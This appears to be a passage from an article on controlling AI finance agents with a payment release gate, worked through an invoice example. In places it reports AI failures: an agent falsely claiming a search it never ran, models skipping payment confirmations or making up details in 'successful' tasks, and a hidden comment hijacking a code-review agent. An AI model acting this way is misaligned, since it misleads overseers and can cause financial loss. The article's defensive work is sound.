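| Did the named issuer produce it, and is it unaltered? | Yes, if the issuer signed it | Sometimes, by comparison with a copy in a register | Rarely, since forensic tools miss many small edits |
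| Does it say what the agent claims? | Ties the claim to a passage, which someone still has to read | Yes for exact values, but a clause needs a support check | No |
| Is it true of the world? | No | Partly, since a second record can contradict the first | Raises suspicion only |
| Does it authorize this action, now, and is it still unused? | Shows what someone approved, but not whether they have withdrawn it | Yes, if the register is current | Finds some duplicates and split invoices |
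| Cost | Software to set up, then almost nothing per check | Access to each system, and staff time for phone calls | Mostly staff time spent on false alarms |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Seconds for a query, up to days for a supplier's answer | None for most requests, hours or days for flagged ones |
| Needs from outsiders | Nothing for tool receipts, but signatures for suppliers' documents | Public registers, banks, and suppliers who answer the phone | Nothing, but the company needs a history of its own payments |

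Some failures show up in only one check. If an agent says it searched the approval system but didn't, and a valid approval happens to exist, only the missing tool receipt reveals the false report. If a supplier signs an invoice for an ordinary amount but delivers too few units, only the goods receipt reveals the shortage. If a supplier sends three well-supported invoices just below an approval limit in one week, only a search across payments reveals that the bill was split.

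All three families of checks can miss collusion. Suppose someone at Northgate had bribed the warehouse clerk to record 120 units when 108 arrived. The order, the goods receipt and the invoice would agree on the quantity, and every signature would be valid. An honest miscount would get through the same way.

About half the frauds in ACFE's survey involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Suppliers were the second most common accomplices, after other employees. To catch this kind of fraud, someone outside the scheme has to look at the goods, for example in a surprise stock count. Rotating the staff who record deliveries also helps, but only 27% of the organizations had job rotation or compulsory vacations when the fraud took place.

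### The order of checks at the release gate

The gate should run the cheapest checks first and leave people until last.

| Check | What happens | Result for NT-2291 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | The gate compares the packet with the list of required records | The approval has no identifier, and an email stands in for the vendor master file |
| 2. Tool receipts | The gate compares the agent's account of its work with the log | No search of the approval system |
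| 3. Issuer | The gate checks the signatures on the original documents | Valid for both the invoice and the email |
| 4. Lookups | The gate fetches the source records | 108 units, $400 a unit, a different bank account, and an approval for up to $45,000 |
| 5. Support | A program or model compares interpretive claims with the text | Clause 6.2 permits payment on invoice only for deposits |
| 6. Pattern screening | The gate compares the request with other payments | A new bank account and a near duplicate, NT-2219 |
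| 7. Human review | A clerk gets the open questions and the records | Northgate denies changing its account, and the duplicate is a false alarm |

Some of this order is unavoidable, since the gate must fetch clause 6.2 before anyone can judge whether it supports a claim. Pattern screening also works better on amounts from source records than on the agent's figures. If the packet is incomplete, the gate can immediately request the missing locators from the agent. After that, it should finish all the automatic checks even if one fails, as it does with the lookups.

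The gate then makes one of three decisions:

- **Release** the action if every required record exists and agrees with the request, and no question remains open.
- **Hold** it if a record is missing, two records conflict, a system doesn't answer, or a pattern search raises an alarm.
- **Refuse** it if a reliable record shows that the action would be wrong, for instance because the company has already paid the invoice or the manager has withdrawn the approval.

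A held request can go ahead once someone resolves the problem. After a refusal, the agent has to submit a new request.

Passing one check should never make up for failing another. If the gate added up points, a valid signature could offset a missing goods receipt. But requiring a pass on every check delays more good payments. If each of six automatic checks wrongly stops 2% of good requests, and these errors are independent, the gate will stop 11.4% of them (1 − 0.98⁶).

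### When a system is down

A payment that depends on several systems is more likely to run into an outage than one that depends on a single system. If a request needs seven lookups, each system is available 99% of the time, and outages are independent, about 7% of requests will run into at least one outage (1 − 0.99⁷).

While the gate holds these requests and retries the lookup, it must never treat a missing answer as a pass, because an attacker who can't forge an approval may still be able to overload the approval system. After a set time, such as four hours, a person can look for the record another way, perhaps by calling the warehouse. When the system comes back, the gate should run the missed lookup and repeat any earlier check whose result could have changed.

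Some actions can't wait, such as a hospital's order for an urgently needed drug. The company should decide in advance which urgent actions people may release without a lookup, and up to what amount. Two people should approve each exception, and the gate should run the skipped check afterwards. The agent must have no way to reach the bank except through the gate, even when the gate fails.

### How the Northgate request ends

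The gate has already rejected the new bank account, and it puts invoice NT-2291 on hold. Warehouse staff search for the 12 missing units and don't find them, so the clerk asks Northgate for a corrected invoice. Northgate cancels NT-2291 and sends invoice NT-2305 for 108 units at $400, a total of $43,200.

The agent submits a new packet, and the gate starts again from the first check, because a pass for one invoice doesn't show that another is valid. The quantity and price now match the order and the goods receipt. The company has paid nothing against order 7714, and clause 6.2 allows payment because the goods have arrived. Under the manufacturer's policy, the $45,000 approval of the order also covers the order's invoices, so it covers this payment.

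The gate takes the bank account from the vendor master file, and the company pays $43,200 to Northgate's old account. It also marks NT-2291 as canceled so that nobody pays it later. The clerk still has to find out why someone placed a $48,000 order on a $45,000 approval, and whether Northgate overcharged on NT-2219.

### Why several checks may be little better than one

Suppose three checks catch 90%, 80% and 60% of bad requests. If they miss cases independently of one another, the share that gets past all three is

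0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8%

But if every bad request that gets past the best check also gets past the other two, the three together miss 10%, and the weaker checks add nothing. Out of 1,000 bad requests, the company would miss 8 in the first case and 100 in the second. The three separate catch rates are the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to tell which case applies.

Checks often miss the same cases because they rely on the same record. If the thief had persuaded a clerk to enter the new account in the vendor master file, the account would have passed a lookup in that file, any rule that trusts account numbers that match the file, and any anomaly score that counts only accounts missing from the file as new. A callback to a genuine number would still have caught the fraud.

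Shared models have a similar effect, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a group of five US accounting and auditing associations, suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models as one control, but this comparison can miss mistakes the models share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families add to one another. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to a support check. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

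effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6 (1 ÷ *φ*).

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the apparent errors are differences in interpretation. A well-worded question about an invoice should be easier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors overlapped less on another kind of task, where ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or prompt style did not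 eliminate the shared errors.

A different kind of evidence can help more than extra judges. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether 3,241 programs were correct, and their majority was right 82.4% of the time. Running a fifth of each program's tests gave the right answer 87.6% of the time, though the comparison favors the tests because the full set of the same tests defined the right answer. When Shu let the test result replace one of the majority's votes on four-to-three splits, accuracy reached only 85.6%, lower than using the tests alone. A gate should therefore not let several models outvote a lookup that can settle the question.

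Disagreement among models is also a poor guide to which requests a person should review. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred when at least five of the seven judges agreed. A company that sent only four-to-three splits to a clerk would have missed about two thirds of the mistakes.

Human review can also depend on the AI. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output from one who redoes the match for some or all of the items. Only the second manager provides a separate check.

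### Separation of duties

The agent that creates a supplier must not approve that supplier's invoices or release the payments. Otherwise one mistake or one successful attack could create a false supplier and pay it.

PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes a similar division of tasks in a product from Coupa, a business software company. Coupa's agent decides which approved invoices belong in a payment run and prepares the batch, but a person or a separate system has to release the money.

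The rule also applies to the gate. COSO advises companies to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. In one of its examples, an agent posts accounting entries automatically when it is confident enough of a match. Several people must approve any change to that confidence threshold, and the new entries are then sampled. An employee able to both change the gate's price tolerance and submit invoices could overcharge the company alone.

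Each agent also needs its own account, with access only to what its task requires. Eftsure cites a report that a hidden comment in a code review request could hijack Microsoft's Azure DevOps agent, which would then act with the reviewer's permissions. Similarly, an accounting agent that uses a finance manager's login would let an attacker who hijacked it act with the manager's permissions.

Separate accounts aren't enough if both agents use the same model and read the same invoice, because one instruction hidden in the invoice could fool both. An IMF note on AI agents in payments lists correlated agent behavior among the risks and separating decisions from their execution among the remedies. The agent or program that approves a payment should therefore never see the free text on the invoice.

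### Whether authority is a bigger risk than invention

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from a finance agent is its authority rather than its tendency to make things up. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments holds powers that companies have spent decades keeping separate.

This is right about the size of the possible loss. An agent with no access to payments can invent an approval without causing any loss, as long as nobody acts on it. An agent with full access can do great harm without inventing anything. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models in a simulated payment system and found that 10 of them sometimes skipped the user's confirmation of the purchase when given a direct instruction such as "Process my payment". GPT-4.1, now an old model, completed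 every payment correctly, but judging by its scores, it skipped the confirmation in roughly 4 of every 1,000 checkouts.

The evidence doesn't show that invention is generally the smaller problem, though. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three older models in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. In 27% to 78% of the tasks that the test counted as successes, the model had committed a violation, such as breaking company policy or making up details. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 78% of the violations involved breaking or misstating policy, whereas Mistral-Large-3 mostly misreported data or policy. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 was the judge as well as one of the models tested, but the kind of failure clearly differed between models.

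The two risks are also hard to separate in practice, because an agent can gain authority by inventing evidence. If a clerk had believed the agent had confirmed approval of NT-2291, the company would have paid $48,600 on a $45,000 approval. A company should limit an agent's authority first, since this caps the loss even from failures that nobody foresaw. But once the agent has to ask for permission, the decision depends on its evidence, so checking that evidence becomes more important.

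### Testing the gate with planted packets

To find out what the gate misses, the company can submit packets with known faults, mixed with good packets.

| Planted packet | Correct result | Check under test |
|---|---|---|
| An approval number that doesn't exist | Hold | Lookup |
| A real approval for a different invoice | Hold | Lookup |
| A claimed search that the agent never ran | Hold until the gate has run the search | Tool receipts |
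| A supplier's signed PDF with one digit changed | Hold | Issuer |
| A clause quoted without its main condition | Hold | Support |
| An invoice paid last month, under a new number | Hold | Lookup and pattern screening |
| A good request while the approval system is off | Hold and retry | Outage rule |
| An unusual payment with all the right records | Release | False alarms |

The company should report two rates:

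false acceptance rate = bad packets released ÷ bad packets planted

false alarm rate = good packets held or refused ÷ good packets tested

A gate can have high combined accuracy and still be useless. If 50 of 10,000 requests are bad, a gate that releases everything is right 99.5% of the time.

The company should also report the false acceptance rate for each kind of fault. Suppose it plants 100 packets with each of four kinds of fault and catches 100, 98, 97 and 65 of them. The overall catch rate is 90%, but a fraudster who uses the fourth kind will get through 35% of the time.

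Planted packets can also show how much the checks overlap. The tester records the result of every check on every packet, even after one check has rejected the packet. Suppose one check misses 10 of 100 bad packets and another misses 20. If the checks are independent, about 2 bad packets should get past both. If 9 get past both, the second check catches only one packet that the first missed, and the company may do better to replace it with a check that uses a different record.

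Someone who didn't build the gate should write the test packets. The tester should check the steps the agent took as well as the result, since the models that skipped a confirmation still paid the right amount. The best test for human reviewers is an unannounced false request in their normal queue, because they are more alert when they know they are being tested. False requests also give reviewers practice, which real bad requests may be too rare to provide. These false requests need a separate block at the bank, so that no money leaves if a reviewer approves one.

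### Sampling released actions

Planted packets show which known faults the gate catches, but not how many bad requests get through in practice. To estimate that number, the company thoroughly examines a random sample of released actions.

Often the sample will contain no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the sample size needed to rule out a rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence:

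*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors found | Work at 20 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 hours |

If the auditor finds one error among 299 cases, the company can rule out only error rates above about 1.6%. To rule out rates above 1% despite one error, it would need a sample of 473. It has to choose that size in advance, because extending a sample whenever an error turns up makes the result look better than it is.

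The same formula applies to planted packets. If the gate catches all 50 packets of one kind, its miss rate for packets like these could still be almost 6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, 299 clean cases rule out only true rates of 1.25% or higher, instead of 1% or higher. An auditor who just repeats the gate's lookups will repeat its mistakes, so for some of the cases the auditor should ask the supplier for a statement of account or count the goods in the warehouse.

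If every payment is equally likely to be sampled, the sample may contain few large payments, even though these may account for most of the money. The company can examine every payment above a certain amount and sample the rest. It can also select payments with probability proportional to their value, which would make the $43,200 payment to Northgate 108 times as likely to be chosen as a $400 payment.

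The error rate among released actions is different from the false acceptance rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the detector let through 5 of the 50 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 10%, but only about 0.05% of all the requests it let through were bad. A low error rate in the sample may mean only that bad requests are rare, and the gate could still fail badly if an attacker started sending more of them. To measure false alarms on real requests, the company has to sample held and refused requests too.

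### When to draw a new sample

A clean sample is evidence only about the system that produced it, so the company should draw a new one after any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools, or to the gate's rules. It should also draw one when it starts using a new kind of supplier or document, and after any fraud that gets through.

Samples from before and after a change can't be added together. If a company has 200 clean cases from the old model and 99 from the new one, it can rule out an error rate of about 3% or higher for the new model, not the 1% it could rule out with 299 clean cases from that model. Until the new sample is complete, more payments should go to human review. A company that makes 1,000 payments a month could collect 299 cases in about nine days if it examined every payment.

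A company may not notice changes that come from outside. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, and a vendor's update to its text-recognition software makes the results worse. The team discovers this in a quarterly review and restores the old version within 24 hours, but mistakes could have built up for months before the review. Running a fixed set of planted packets every night would reveal the problem much sooner. Contracts with AI vendors should also require notice of updates.

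### What to log

An auditor must be able to reconstruct each decision from the log, including decisions to hold or refuse. For each request, the company should keep:

- the evidence packet as the agent submitted it, with a hash
- the agent's identity and the versions of its model, instructions and tools
- every lookup, with the query, the time, and the raw answer or the failure
- the result of each check and the version of the rule behind it
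- the text that any AI judge received, and its answer
- the final decision, who made it, and which records that person opened
- the payment reference and any later correction

The gate and the systems it queries, not the agent, should write these entries. Eftsure likewise recommends recording activity at the system boundary instead of relying on the agent's report.

One request can leave entries in several companies' systems, including the buyer's, the supplier's and the bank's. Fortune (2026) describes giving each job a unique code, called a task reference, which every participating company puts in its own records. The code contains no name or account number, and it doesn't authorize anything by itself. Investigators could use it to find all the entries for one payment without matching them by amount and date.

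The log will contain bank details and personal data, so the company should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting each kind of entry. That date should fall after the deadline for disputing the payment and after the next audit.
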